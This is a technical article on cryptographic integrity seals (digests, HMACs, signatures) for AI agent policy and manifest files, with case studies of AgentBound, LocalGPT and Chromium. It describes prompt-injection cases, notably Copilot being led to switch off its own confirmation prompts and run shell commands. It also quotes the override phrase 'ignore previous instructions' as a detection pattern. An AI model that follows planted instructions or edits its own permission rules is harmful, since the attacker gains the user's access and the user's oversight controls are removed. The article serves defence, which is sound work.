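# Signed Integrity Seals for AI Agent Security Policies and Manifests

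## What agent policies and manifests are, and what a seal adds

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, fetch web pages or query a database. Software around the model decides which calls to allow, and it usually reads the rules from ordinary files on disk. Anyone who can edit those files can expand what the agent is allowed to do. An integrity seal is a cryptographic value computed from such a file. A program checks the seal at startup or before use to detect unauthorised edits.

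*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the agent's loop with an agent that documents a code repository. It has one tool for reading and writing local files and another for fetching web pages. The agent sends the user's request to the model, the model responds with a request to call a tool, and the agent makes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the agent stops without one, for instance after a timeout. Most agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The programs that provide the tools are called MCP servers, though many are small programs on the user's own computer. Such a program normally runs with all the rights of the person who started the agent, so it can read that person's private keys whether or not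 it needs them.

### Policies and manifests

A policy is one or more files that define what an agent may and may not do. "Manifest" can mean either a file that declares the parts of an agent or tool and the capabilities it requests, or a file that lists other files with a short fingerprint of each.

In AgentBound, an access control system for MCP servers, each server comes with a JSON manifest. It contains a short English description and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, reading environment variables or opening outgoing network connections. These entries are general, and the exact directory or web address is specified only when the server runs, with the user's approval. An enforcement program starts the server in an isolated container with no privileges and grants only the access that both the manifest and the user allow. If the agent requests a permission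 that the manifest does not cover, the program aborts the run.

Writing such manifests seems practical. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' maintainers. Seventeen maintainers accepted the draft, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and the rest never replied, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 who accepted or rejected. When compared with 48 manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand, the drafts agreed on 96.5% of capabilities. In the security tests, the container stopped attacks that tried to access files or hosts outside the permitted set. It did not stop a poisoned tool description that led the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because every call in that attack was permitted.

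The adversary in those tests controls an MCP server. Someone who can edit the manifest has an easier job, because once they add a new capability to the list, the enforcement program no longer blocks it and the user's consent dialog is the only remaining check.

A policy can be very short. This one is invented and follows no particular product's format:

```json
{
  "version": 7,
  "network_allow": ["api.example.com"],
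  "write_deny": ["/home/ana/.credentials"]
}
```

The second line holds a number that the owner raises with each edit. The third lets the agent contact only one network host. The fourth forbids it to write to the folder where the user, Ana, keeps her passwords and access tokens. An attacker who adds a host to line three has a route for sending data out, and one who empties the list on line four can have the agent overwrite Ana's credentials. Both edits take a few keystrokes and leave the file valid JSON.

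### Why attackers want to change these files

MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers this kind of edit. A malicious change to a configuration file persists after the session ends and affects every agent that shares the file. It can also disable the controls that involve a human before a harmful action. The OpenClaw project's published threat model for its own agent also includes configuration tampering.

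GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025, CVE-2025-53773. In the code editor VS Code, Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and its edits were saved straight to disk. Those files included the project's settings file, where one experimental setting turned off every confirmation prompt. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how text planted in source code or on a web page could lead Copilot to turn on that setting and then run shell commands without asking. (Planting text that a model then follows as an instruction is called prompt injection.) Embrace The Red reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record, rates the possible damage as high but lists no known exploitation at the time of disclosure. The flaw matters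 for seals because the agent could edit its own rules for an attacker who had no account on the machine and had not broken into anything.

*TrustFall* (Utevsky, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026) tested how four command-line coding tools handle configuration files that arrive with a project: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four read these files from the project folder and start the helper programs they define as soon as the user accepts a prompt to trust the folder. The preselected answer is yes in every tool. The helper then runs with the user's full rights, before the model has done anything. On servers that build and test code automatically, Claude Code runs without a terminal and the prompt never appears.

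Anthropic declined the report, holding that a user who accepts the prompt consents to everything in the project, including helper programs. Utevsky does not dispute that rule but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the prompt leaves out. Claude Code's prompt has not mentioned the helper programs since version 2.1, while Gemini CLI lists them by name.

In TrustFall, the project files reach the victim exactly as the attacker wrote them, so a check that only looks for changes will find none. To help here, a seal must establish who vouched for the files as well as whether they are intact.

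### Digest, HMAC and signature

In the formulas below, m stands for the exact bytes of the policy. The verifier is the program that checks the seal and decides whether the agent may use the policy.

A digest is a short fixed-length value that a hash function computes from the file:

h = H(m)

With the hash function SHA-256, the digest h is 256 bits long however large the file is. To check the file, the verifier hashes it again and compares the two values. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* sets out this procedure step by step. No secret is involved, so anyone can make or check a digest.

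Suppose Ana stores h in a second file next to the policy. If a disk error or a careless edit alters the policy, its hash no longer matches h and the verifier detects the change. But an attacker who empties line four can run the same public hash function over the new file and replace h with the result, so the values match again. Schäfer (2025), in *Modification Check Values*, makes the same distinction for the CRC, a simple checksum meant for random transmission errors: an attacker can recompute it after the change, or choose a change that leaves the checksum the same. A cryptographic hash function prevents only the second attack.

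Wong (2017) argues this point in *A hash function does not provide integrity!* Readers objected that a digest does protect a download if it arrives over a secure connection, and the reply was that the connection then provides part of the protection. Sequoia PGP's *Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* (2026) takes the milder view that a checksum file on a trusted server is somewhat less secure than a signature, but needs much simpler software and spares the user the trouble of finding and verifying a certificate. The two views are compatible, because a digest is only as trustworthy as the place that stores it. A digest stored next to the policy gives very little protection against an attacker.

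According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex hashes the definition of each hook (a command that runs automatically at a set point in a session) and skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. The digest covers only the definition, so a script it points to can change unnoticed.

An HMAC brings in a secret key k:

t = HMAC(k, m)

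Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, give the construction in full:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here k₀ is the key adjusted to the block size of the hash function (512 bits for SHA-256), and ipad and opad are two fixed byte patterns. The sign ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit with exclusive-or, and ‖ joins them end to end. The function hashes the file together with the key, then hashes the result with the key again. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the result with t. Without k, an attacker who has changed the policy cannot produce the matching t.

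HMAC uses the same key to make and check a seal, so any program that can check a seal can also forge one. A correct t shows that someone who knew k made it, but if Ana and her verifier both hold k, an outsider cannot tell from t which of them made it.

A signature splits the key in two. The owner signs with a private key sk, and the verifier checks with the matching public key pk:

s = Sign(sk, m)

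Verify(pk, m, s) = valid or invalid

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that only the holder of sk can make s, and anyone with pk can check it. The signing algorithm usually works on a digest of the file. The agent's machine never needs sk, so Ana can sign the policy on another computer and then copy the policy, the signature and the public key to the agent's machine.

The public key can be open to everyone, but the verifier must have the right one. The Apache Software Foundation warns people who download its software that an attacker can create a key, publish it under a developer's name and sign a malicious release with it, and that the signature will then verify. Every verifier therefore needs a trust anchor, which is a key, an identity or a stored value that it accepts without further proof. TrustFall shows why the anchor must come from outside the project. A hostile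 project could include a valid signature by its own author and the public key to check it, but the signature would be worthless unless the verifier already had its own list of acceptable signers.

### Four levels of access

How much a seal achieves depends on what the attacker can access. Four levels of access cover the main cases, each adding to the one before. The table applies them to the example policy, assuming the attacker has emptied line four and the verifier then checks the file.

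| Level | What the attacker can do | Digest beside the policy | HMAC | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the policy | Change detected | Change detected | Change detected |
| 2 | Also write the seal | Missed | Change detected | Change detected |
| 3 | Also read or use the signing key | Missed (there is no key) | Missed | Missed |
| 4 | Also change the verifier or its trust anchor | Missed | Missed | Missed |

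At level 2, the only attack left against an HMAC or a signature is to restore an older policy together with its old, valid seal. This is called rollback, and it helps the attacker only if some earlier version was more permissive.

HMACs and signatures fare the same in principle at level 3, but level 3 is usually easier to reach with an HMAC. An HMAC's "signing key" is k, which the verifier needs at every check, so k tends to be stored on the same machine as the agent, as it is with the local assistant LocalGPT. An agent running under Ana's account may well be able to read it. With a signature, which the agent sandbox nono uses, the attacker needs access to a private key that may be on a different computer. At level 4, the attacker doesn't need the owner's key under either scheme. An attacker who can replace the stored public key can sign with their own key, and one who can rewrite the verifier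 can remove the check.

In the 2025 flaw, Copilot had level 1 access to its settings file. If a seal had been stored in the same writable folder, Copilot could have changed it too, which is level 2 access, and a bare digest would have failed.

### Detecting a change and preventing it

None of these values stops anyone from writing to a file, so Ana's policy is just as writable with a signature beside it. The signature lets the verifier detect an edit at the next check, and the edit stays harmless only if the verifier then refuses to load the policy. In the Copilot case, the new setting took effect immediately, mid-session, so checking a seal only at startup would have been too late.

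Monitoring can detect some configuration changes without cryptography. The security company Elastic publishes a rule, *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, that raises an alert when an AI tool's configuration is changed by a program that does not normally touch it. Someone still has to read the alert and act on it.

Prevention means removing the ability to write to the file, or making the write ineffective. Embrace The Red recommends that a human approve an agent's file edits before they happen. Utevsky points to Claude Code's managed settings, which override anything in a project folder. An administrator installs them in a location that the operating system protects from the user. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, has rarely seen organisations configure these settings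 securely. Locking is also less suitable for a policy that travels with a project or that several people edit, because somebody must still be able to change it. For such a policy, a seal can distinguish the edits its owner approved from the rest.

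## Which files and fields the seal covers

A seal reveals changes only in the data that went into it. Suppose Ana's agent reads two files at startup: the example policy, saved as policy.json, and tools.json, a manifest that declares the agent's tools. To seal both, a program first selects the files and puts each one in canonical form, an agreed exact byte layout. It then hashes each result, lists the file names with their digests, and seals the list. With C for the conversion to canonical form and f₁ to fₙ for the files, the steps are:

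dᵢ = H(C(fᵢ))

L = (type, (name₁, d₁), …, (nameₙ, dₙ))

s = Sign(sk, C(L))

The first entry of L gives its document type. L is also a manifest, meaning a list of files with their digests. At startup the verifier rebuilds L from the files on disk and checks the signature s against it. An edit to either file changes that file's digest and therefore L, so one seal covers both. An HMAC can replace the signature without changing the other steps.

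The seal has to cover every file that a sealed file refers to. OpenClaw's configuration can pull in other files through an `$include` entry, and a seal on the main file alone would leave those files unprotected. Codex's hook digests also leave referenced files unprotected.

### Canonical form

These two texts have the same meaning in JSON:

```json
{
  "version": 7,
  "network_allow": ["api.example.com"],
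  "write_deny": ["/home/ana/.credentials"]
}
```

```json
{"write_deny":["\/home\/ana\/.credentials"],"version":7.0,"network_allow":["api.example.com"]}
```

The second text has its entries in a different order and on one line, with 7 written as 7.0 and an optional backslash before each slash. The bytes differ, so the SHA-256 digests differ too. An editor that reformats the file when saving it can cause the same mismatch, and the verifier would then reject a policy whose rules had not changed.

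Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form for JSON that removes such differences, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It drops the whitespace between elements and sorts the entries of every object by name, including objects inside other objects. It writes numbers and strings the way JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30, and it encodes the result in UTF-8. Both texts above become:

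```json
{"network_allow":["api.example.com"],"version":7,"write_deny":["/home/ana/.credentials"]}
```

The program hashes this line, while Ana can keep the more readable version on disk.

JCS preserves array order because order can carry meaning, as in a list of rules where the first match wins. Swapping two hosts in network_allow would therefore break the seal even if the agent ignores their order.

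JCS treats every number as a double-precision value, which cannot represent all integers above 2⁵³. The integers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 therefore have the same canonical form, so changing one to the other would not break the seal. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing longer integers as strings.

JCS also forbids two entries with the same name in one object. Some JSON parsers keep the first duplicate and others keep the last. If a policy had two write_deny lists, one strict and one empty, the verifier's parser might keep the strict list and find the seal valid, while the agent's parser kept the empty one. The verifier has to reject such a file.

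Hashing the file's raw bytes avoids the number problem, but then any reformatting breaks the seal. Git, for example, can change a file's line endings when it copies a project to a Windows machine. Raw bytes do let the verifier check the seal before it parses anything, whereas with JCS it must first parse a file it does not yet trust. Rundgren and colleagues require the verifier to check that the JSON is well formed, then that the content follows the application's rules, and then the signature, stopping if any check fails. For a policy with its seal in a separate file, raw bytes are probably simpler.

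### A seal inside the document

Some formats store the seal in the file it protects. Adding the seal changes the file, so the seal cannot be part of its own input. In the procedure RFC 8785 recommends, Ana's program canonicalises the policy, signs the result and then adds the signature to the file as a new entry. The verifier parses the file, saves the signature, removes that entry, canonicalises the rest and checks the saved signature against it.

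The sealed input can include other information about the seal, such as the signer's key or the date. If a format leaves that information unsealed, as LocalGPT does with its metadata, the verifier should not rely on it.

Parslee-ai's *car_bundle*, a library that signs and verifies agents packaged for the agent software CAR, clears only the signature field before computing the bytes to sign, so the signature also covers the signer's public key. An early draft added the key to the manifest after computing those bytes. Verification failed because the verifier hashed a manifest that included the key, while the signer had signed one without it. A test that signed a manifest and immediately verified it caught the mistake.

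CAR manifests use TOML, a configuration format with no official canonical form, so the library converts them to JSON before signing. The conversion does not follow JCS. It sorts keys only in free-form maps, such as the list of environment variables, and writes all other fields in the order the source code declares them, although a comment in the code describes sorted keys. This works as long as the same library signs and verifies, but a verifier in another language would have to copy the order exactly. The conversion also drops any entry that the library has no field for, so someone could add such an entry to a signed manifest without breaking the signature. That is harmless only if no other program reads the raw file.

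### One file or a whole directory

Many agents load skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files for a particular kind of task. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a single signature that covers everything in the folder except the file that holds it, skill.oms.sig.

The format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to sign machine learning models, which also consist of many files: weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. An OMS signature file lists every file with its digest and includes one signature over the whole list. The reference software comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The verifier first checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares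 the results with the signed list (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

The alternative is a separate seal for each file, which is how the sandbox nono protects the instruction files that agents read. *nono-cli 0.64.0* looks for files whose names match a set of patterns and checks for a seal beside each one. It doesn't check other files.

The table compares the two approaches for an attacker with level 2 access to the folder.

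| Change to the folder | A seal for each file | One seal, strict check | One seal, unsigned files ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a sealed file | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Delete a sealed file | Missed if its seal goes too | Detected | Detected |
| Add a file | Missed unless every file needs a seal | Detected | Missed |
| Combine files from two sealed versions | Missed | Detected | Detected |

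The last row matters when files depend on each other. For example, a new tools.json might add a powerful tool, and a new policy.json might restrict it. With separate seals, an attacker could keep the new tools.json and restore the old policy.json, and both seals would be valid.

A strict directory seal is inconvenient when the agent writes logs or notes into the same folder, because every new file makes the check fail. The verifier that NVIDIA recommends has an option, `--ignore-unsigned-files`, that accepts unsigned files while still detecting changes to the signed ones. However, an added file can change how the signed files behave even if they are intact. A Python script normally looks for modules in its own folder first, so an added file can be loaded in place of a library that the script relies on. NVIDIA advises strict checks for production releases unless there is a documented reason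 to allow extra files.

Exempting only specific, named paths from the seal leaves fewer files unchecked than a broader exemption would. For example, IBM's instructions for verifying its signed models exclude only .git and .gitattributes. An agent's logs need no exemption if they are kept outside the signed folder.

Default settings can also leave files unsealed. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the reference library leaves out four Git-related paths by default, including the .github folder. That makes sense for model weights but less so for agents, since GitHub Copilot reads a project's standing instructions from a file in .github. The library is stricter about symbolic links (entries that point to a file elsewhere) and stops with an error unless the user allows them.

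CAR shows how much a narrow selection can miss. An agent's folder can contain identity.md, skills.jsonl and policies.json as well as manifest.toml, but in version 0.9.0 of Parslee-ai's library the signature covers only manifest.toml. The developers left the other files to a third phase or later, so anyone who edits policies.json in the meantime leaves the signature valid. (At this stage CAR only warned about a bad signature anyway.)

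The developers considered this sufficient for agents that run as separate programs, because those have no such data files. The manifest can also contain the SHA-256 digest of the agent's program, and the installer checks a downloaded program against it, so the signature protects the program indirectly. The signature also covers the manifest's lists of required, optional and denied capabilities, but the manifest has no digest field for policies.json. The gap therefore affects agents that consist of data files, because their policy can be in a file the signature doesn't cover.

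### The file's name and type

Suppose Ana signs two policies. One is the strict policy.json she uses every day. The other, test-policy.json, has an empty write_deny list and is meant for a spare machine with nothing on it. If each signature covers only the content, an attacker with level 2 access can copy the test policy and its signature over the everyday ones. The verifier will accept them because Ana signed that content.

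Sealing the file name prevents an attacker from substituting a signed test-policy.json for policy.json. The signed data includes "test-policy.json", so the verifier rejects the file when it is checking policy.json. If Ana has a policy.json in each of several projects, the sealed data should also identify the project. Otherwise, an attacker can move a signed policy from one project to another.

Sealing the document's type matters when one key signs several kinds of document. Ana might use her key to sign policies, tool manifests and reports. A program written to read one kind could accept another as valid, particularly if both are JSON and the program ignores entries it does not recognise. If the seal covers the type, the verifier can reject the wrong kind before the agent uses it.

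*nono-cli 0.64.0* makes both checks. It first rejects any seal that is not for an instruction file, then compares the sealed name with the file's name and the sealed digest with the file's content. It verifies the signature last, so the earlier comparisons use data it has not yet authenticated. This is safe because it accepts the file only if the signature is also valid.

### Settings outside the sealed files

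The rules an agent applies often come from several places. A program may combine a configuration file in the project with another in the user's home folder, then apply environment variables (named values it receives at startup) and any changes made while it runs. The result is the effective policy. If a source outside the seal has higher priority than the sealed file, it can override a rule in that file while the seal remains valid.

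*Cascading Configuration Resolution*, a set of notes on OpenClaw's code, lists five configuration layers. OpenClaw keeps the overrides in the highest layer in memory and never writes them to the configuration file, so a seal on that file cannot cover them.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, illustrates the difficulty, although it used a frozen file rather than a cryptographic seal. In March 2026, users had to recreate the sandbox even to change the model. The experimental pull request *feat* (ericksoa, 2026) proposed keeping OpenClaw's main configuration file, openclaw.json, frozen and adding a second file for overrides, with an environment variable giving its location. When OpenClaw loaded its configuration, the new code would merge the overrides into the frozen settings but discard any for the gateway, OpenClaw's central server process, whose access token was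 in the frozen file.

Under this design, a seal on openclaw.json would stay valid whatever the overrides file contained, so the protection depends on the merging code. The command for changing settings accepted only fields from an approved list, but the merging code blocked only the gateway settings, so someone who could write the overrides file directly could change everything else. CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, also found that the filters were case-sensitive and would let through a setting spelled "Gateway".

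The pull request was still open on March 26, 2026, and NemoClaw does not appear to have adopted the separate overrides file. NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* describes a config set command similar to the one ericksoa proposed, but operators edit openclaw.json itself while a lock called "shields" is down. NVIDIA calls that file the source of truth at runtime, but some settings come from elsewhere. For example, an environment variable can open the dashboard to every network interface the next time the user connects.

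A verifier can deal with overrides by checking a seal on the effective policy, after it has merged all the sources. This covers everything that affects the rules at that moment, but each legitimate change then needs a new seal. A more flexible approach is to let overrides tighten the sealed policy but never loosen it:

network_allow = sealed network_allow ∩ override network_allow

write_deny = sealed write_deny ∪ override write_deny

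The agent may contact a host only if both the sealed list and the override's list include it, and may not write to a folder if either list forbids it. If an override leaves out a list, the sealed one applies unchanged. An override can therefore protect another folder immediately, but it cannot add a host to Ana's policy. Ana needs her signing key only to give the agent more access.

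## Seals made with a secret key kept on the same machine

The simplest place to keep Ana's key is the computer that runs the agent. LocalGPT keeps its key there. LocalGPT is a personal assistant written in Rust that runs on the user's machine, stores its memory in text files and can carry out scheduled tasks unattended. The public source code of version 0.1.3 contains the whole procedure for sealing a policy with an HMAC and checking the seal.

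The policy is a text file, LocalGPT.md, whose contents LocalGPT adds near the end of the text the model reads on each turn. The rules in it work only if the model follows them. According to LocalGPT's documentation, users can include anything the assistant should keep in mind, such as coding conventions. A block of safety rules built into the program always comes last, because the developers expect recent text to influence a model most. They intend the user's policy to tighten the built-in rules, never relax them.

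### How LocalGPT makes the seal

LocalGPT 0.1.3 keeps the key in its state directory and the policy in a workspace folder inside it:

```
~/.localgpt/
├── .device_key
├── .security_audit.jsonl
└── workspace/
    ├── LocalGPT.md
    └── .localgpt_manifest.json
```

The key k is 32 random bytes from the operating system's random number generator. On Unix systems, LocalGPT sets the key file's permissions to 0600, so only the file's owner can read or write it. On Windows it sets no permissions. It never overwrites an existing key, so later seals use the same k.

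When Ana runs the command `localgpt md sign`, the program reads the policy text m and computes its SHA-256 digest and its HMAC under k. It writes both to a manifest, here meaning a file that records digests. This example has invented, shortened values:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "hmac_sha256": "9f2c…",
  "signed_at": "2026-03-02T09:15:00+00:00",
  "signed_by": "cli",
  "content_sha256": "41d0…"
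}
```

The version number refers to the manifest's format. The signer is "cli" for the command line or "gui" for the graphical interface.

The HMAC covers only m, so anyone who can write the manifest can change the date or the signer without breaking the seal. The verifier ignores both fields, so such a change doesn't affect which policy the agent loads, but it can mislead Ana. In LocalGPT's command-line code, `localgpt md status` prints the date right after the words "Valid (signed and verified)", and a reader would naturally assume that the seal protects the date too. According to a comment in the signing code, the signer is never "agent", but the function records whatever name the calling code gives it. Adding both fields to the HMAC's input would protect them but would not prevent rollback.

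### The check at session start

LocalGPT checks the policy at the start of every session, in this order:

1. Find LocalGPT.md and read it.
2. Find the manifest.
3. Parse the manifest.
4. Read the device key and confirm that it is 32 bytes long.
5. Compute the policy's SHA-256 digest and compare it with the recorded one.
6. Compute the HMAC and compare it with the recorded one.
7. Clean the text and search it for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions".

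The check stops at the first failure. It has six possible outcomes, which Ana can also see by running `localgpt md verify`.

| Outcome | Cause | What the command tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every step succeeds | The policy's length |
| Missing | There is no policy file, or LocalGPT cannot read it | Only the built-in rules apply |
| Unsigned | There is a policy but no manifest | Sign the policy |
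| Manifest corrupted | LocalGPT cannot parse the manifest or read the key | Sign again |
| Tamper detected | The digest or the HMAC does not match | The file changed after signing; sign again |
| Suspicious content | The seal is correct, but the text contains a suspicious phrase | The phrases found |

LocalGPT loads the user's policy only if the outcome is "valid". In the other five cases, the session continues with the built-in rules alone.

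The advice to sign again is risky after tampering. If Ana follows it without reading the file first, she seals the attacker's text with her own key. LocalGPT also shows the "manifest corrupted" message when the key is missing, so Ana may check the wrong file. If she signs again in that case, LocalGPT creates a new key, and she may never learn that the old one disappeared.

Step 5 adds no protection, since the HMAC covers the same text. The developers describe it as a quick check.

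Because of step 7, the model may read something different from what Ana sealed. LocalGPT replaces certain markers in the text and cuts the policy off after 4,096 characters, so a rule near the end of a long policy may never reach the model, even though the outcome is "valid". LocalGPT would probably reject the entire policy if a rule quoted an injection phrase to forbid it.

### The example policy at levels 1 to 3

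Suppose Ana copies the example policy into LocalGPT.md. The seal works on any text, so she can leave the policy as JSON. The model reads the write_deny list as an instruction.

At level 1, the attacker can write only to the policy, and empties line four. The digest no longer matches when the next session starts, and LocalGPT reports tampering.

At level 2, the attacker can also write to the manifest and replace the recorded digest with the digest of the new text. Step 5 then succeeds, but step 6 fails because the attacker cannot compute the HMAC without k. An attacker might have this access if Ana synchronises the workspace with another computer, or shares only that folder with a container, while the key stays outside the folder.

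At level 3, the attacker can read k and compute the correct HMAC for the altered policy, which LocalGPT then accepts. The attacker may not need to read k at all. The signing command requires no password, so any process that can run it under Ana's account can sign with k through LocalGPT.

Even at levels 1 and 2, detecting the change does not restore Ana's rule. LocalGPT drops the whole policy, and the built-in rules contain nothing specific to her credentials folder, so the attacker still succeeds in removing that restriction. Deleting LocalGPT.md has the same effect and attracts less attention, because LocalGPT logs a warning about an altered or unsigned policy but treats a missing one as normal for a new workspace and records it only in the debug log.

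The developers describe this fallback as failing closed. That is accurate when an attacker adds text, because that text never reaches the model, but less accurate when an attacker removes restrictions, because the agent then runs with fewer rules than Ana chose. A verifier configured to require a policy could stop the agent from starting without one.

### Why owner-only permissions are not enough

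Unix applies file permissions according to the user account that a process runs under, whatever the program is. LocalGPT runs under Ana's account and needs k at every session start, so her account must be able to read it. Every other program she runs can then read it too, including an installer, an editor plug-in or a shell command started by the agent. Mode 0600 keeps out other people with ordinary accounts on the same computer, but not an administrator.

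LocalGPT adds its own restrictions to the agent's tools. According to comments in the code, the tools for reading files and searching memory cannot reach the key. A list of protected files also stops the write and edit tools from changing the policy, the manifest, the key or the audit log.

Shell commands do not go through those tools. LocalGPT inspects each command before running it, but its security documentation calls this a "best-effort heuristic check" and adds that true enforcement requires sandboxing by the operating system. A command can refer to the same file in many ways, or a script can compute the file's name while running, so inspecting the command's text will miss some cases. The operating system can apply a restriction when the process tries to open the file.

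Later releases include such a sandbox. LocalGPT 0.3.0 keeps the same kind of seal, renames the key file and runs the agent's shell commands under restrictions that the kernel enforces. On Linux it uses Landlock, which limits the files a process can open, and seccomp, which limits the requests it can make to the kernel. On macOS it uses Apple's Seatbelt. The sandbox blocks access to the network and to sensitive folders such as ~/.ssh. The documentation's examples of blocked folders do not include the folder that holds the device key, so a user who relies on the seal should test whether a shell command can read the key.

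LocalGPT can use Claude CLI, Anthropic's command-line program, to supply the model, but that program runs outside the sandbox with access to the user's system. The sample configuration for version 0.3.0 selects this option. The core library had reached version 0.3.6 by April 2026. LocalGPT's website describes the shell sandbox as "Not a guarantee — defense in depth."

LocalGPT's audit log is a partial safeguard. It records each signing, detected change and blocked write, and each entry contains the SHA-256 digest of the previous one, so editing only an old entry breaks the chain of digests. But the chain uses no secret, so an attacker who can write to the log can change an entry and recalculate all the digests after it, just as they could replace a digest stored beside a policy.

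### Chromium's Secure Preferences

Browser makers faced the same problem years earlier. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Opera and Brave are based, keeps sensitive settings, including the homepage, search engine and installed extensions, in a JSON file called Secure Preferences. Before late 2012, any program on the computer could install an extension by editing that file, and makers of unwanted toolbars did so. Google responded by adding HMACs in version 25.

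Picazo-Sanchez, Schneider and Sabelfeld, in *HMAC and “Secure Preferences”*, reconstructed the scheme and showed in 2020 why it failed. Each setting has its own HMAC:

tᵢ = HMAC(seed, device ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ)

The seed is the secret key. Because the input includes the setting's name, an attacker cannot move a sealed value from one setting to another. Chromium derives the device value from the Windows account identifier or the Mac's hardware identifier, so the HMACs fail if someone copies the file to a different computer. On Linux the device value is empty. Another HMAC, the super_mac, covers all the others. Chromium computes the HMACs when it closes and checks them when it next opens. If one is wrong, it normally resets that setting to its default.

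The seed was not secret. Chrome shipped its seed in a resource file, and Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues found the same value on all 100 computers they checked, across Windows, macOS and Linux. In Edge, Opera and Brave, the seed was an empty string on Windows and macOS. Any local program could also look up the device value. An attacker who could write the settings and their seals (level 2) could therefore make valid HMACs.

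The researchers wrote a program that installed, removed, enabled and disabled extensions without triggering the check. It worked on versions from February 2017 through the latest one in 2020, and an older method from an internet forum worked on earlier versions back to version 25. Axelsson and Sundling had already defeated the check on Windows in a thesis at Chalmers, the same Swedish university.

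Their work also exposed a problem that could affect agent manifests. A browser extension declares the permissions it wants in a manifest, and the user approves them at installation. Chromium copied the permissions into Secure Preferences and did not check the original manifest again. By editing the copy, the researchers' program could give an extension permissions the user had never approved. An agent that saves approved capabilities in a second file would need to protect that file as well as the manifest.

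Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues tried to repair the scheme by replacing Chrome's fixed seed with a random one. After one warning and a reset, the browser worked normally. But as in LocalGPT's similar design, a program running as the user can find the seed on the disk. They then generated a new seed at every launch, but that invalidated all the existing HMACs, so Chromium kept trying to restore its settings. They recommended keeping the seed in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can store keys, or in a protected area of the processor. Not every computer has a TPM. The hardware would also have to let only the browser use the seed, because an attacker who can get the chip to make a seal doesn't need to read the seed.

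### What browser makers changed

The researchers reported their findings to all four browser makers. Brave began working on a fix, while Microsoft and Opera deferred to the Chromium project. Google replied that defeating the HMAC was a sign that a program violated its policy on unwanted software. By that reasoning, the HMAC has some value even if other programs can forge it, because an installer that recalculates it cannot easily pass off the change as an accident.

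A reasonable argument for going no further is that a program that can edit the browser's settings can often do worse, such as replacing the browser itself, which is level 4 access. *User Profiles* (Somé, Airan and colleagues, 2025) argues that browsers should defend against such attackers anyway, citing malicious software packages that had full control of a machine and still went after browser data. The paper also shows that a website can sometimes change browser files through the File System Access API, a Chromium feature that lets web pages work with files on the user's disk. Such a website cannot simply replace the browser or ask the operating system for a key, so a properly protected seal could stop it.

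Somé and colleagues also found that Chromium checked the integrity of extensions and preferences, but not of cookies, custom root certificates or camera permissions. Some browser makers suggested ways to protect these files, while others considered the attacks out of scope and thought file security was the operating system's job.

Chromium later added a second set of HMACs, stored in the registry, Windows's central database of settings. This extra check did not reset any settings when introduced. In the current code, the seed for the registry HMACs is a fixed phrase in Chromium's public source, so these HMACs have the same weakness as the first set.

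A newer change relies on the operating system. For each protected setting, Chromium now also computes a plain SHA-256 digest and encrypts it:

eᵢ = Encrypt(SHA-256(seed ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ))

To check a setting, the browser decrypts eᵢ and compares the result with a newly computed digest. The seed no longer has to be secret, because a forger would need the encryption key. Chromium turns this check on by default, and its developers now call the original HMAC the "legacy MAC". On company-managed Windows computers, the encrypted digest protects the settings, and the browser accepts the old HMACs without checking them because an employee's settings may move between machines with different device values.

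The strength of the new seal depends on which programs can use the encryption key. The main browser process creates the objects that encrypt and decrypt data, and Chromium's documentation warns that any process that receives one can decrypt data encrypted with the others. If the operating system also releases the key to any program the user runs, an attacker at level 3 can still forge the encrypted digest. If it releases the key only to the browser, the attacker must first take control of the browser. Chromium must also stop accepting settings that have only the old HMAC, or an attacker could delete the encrypted digest and forge the HMAC.

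Attackers still exploit this weakness. McAfee describes malware that adds a malicious extension to Chrome, Brave and Edge, then recalculates the values meant to reveal the change. A 2026 advisory from UVCyber describes a similar campaign, Silent Swap, whose installers close the browser before editing its settings files. In newer browser versions, the attackers also have to persuade the user to turn on developer mode.

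On Android and ChromeOS, Chromium does not seal these settings. According to a comment in Chromium's code, this protection is unnecessary where other apps cannot access the browser's storage. LocalGPT's key lacks that separation on an ordinary desktop, unless Ana runs the agent under a separate account or in a sandbox that cannot reach the key.

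## Public-key seals and whose signature counts

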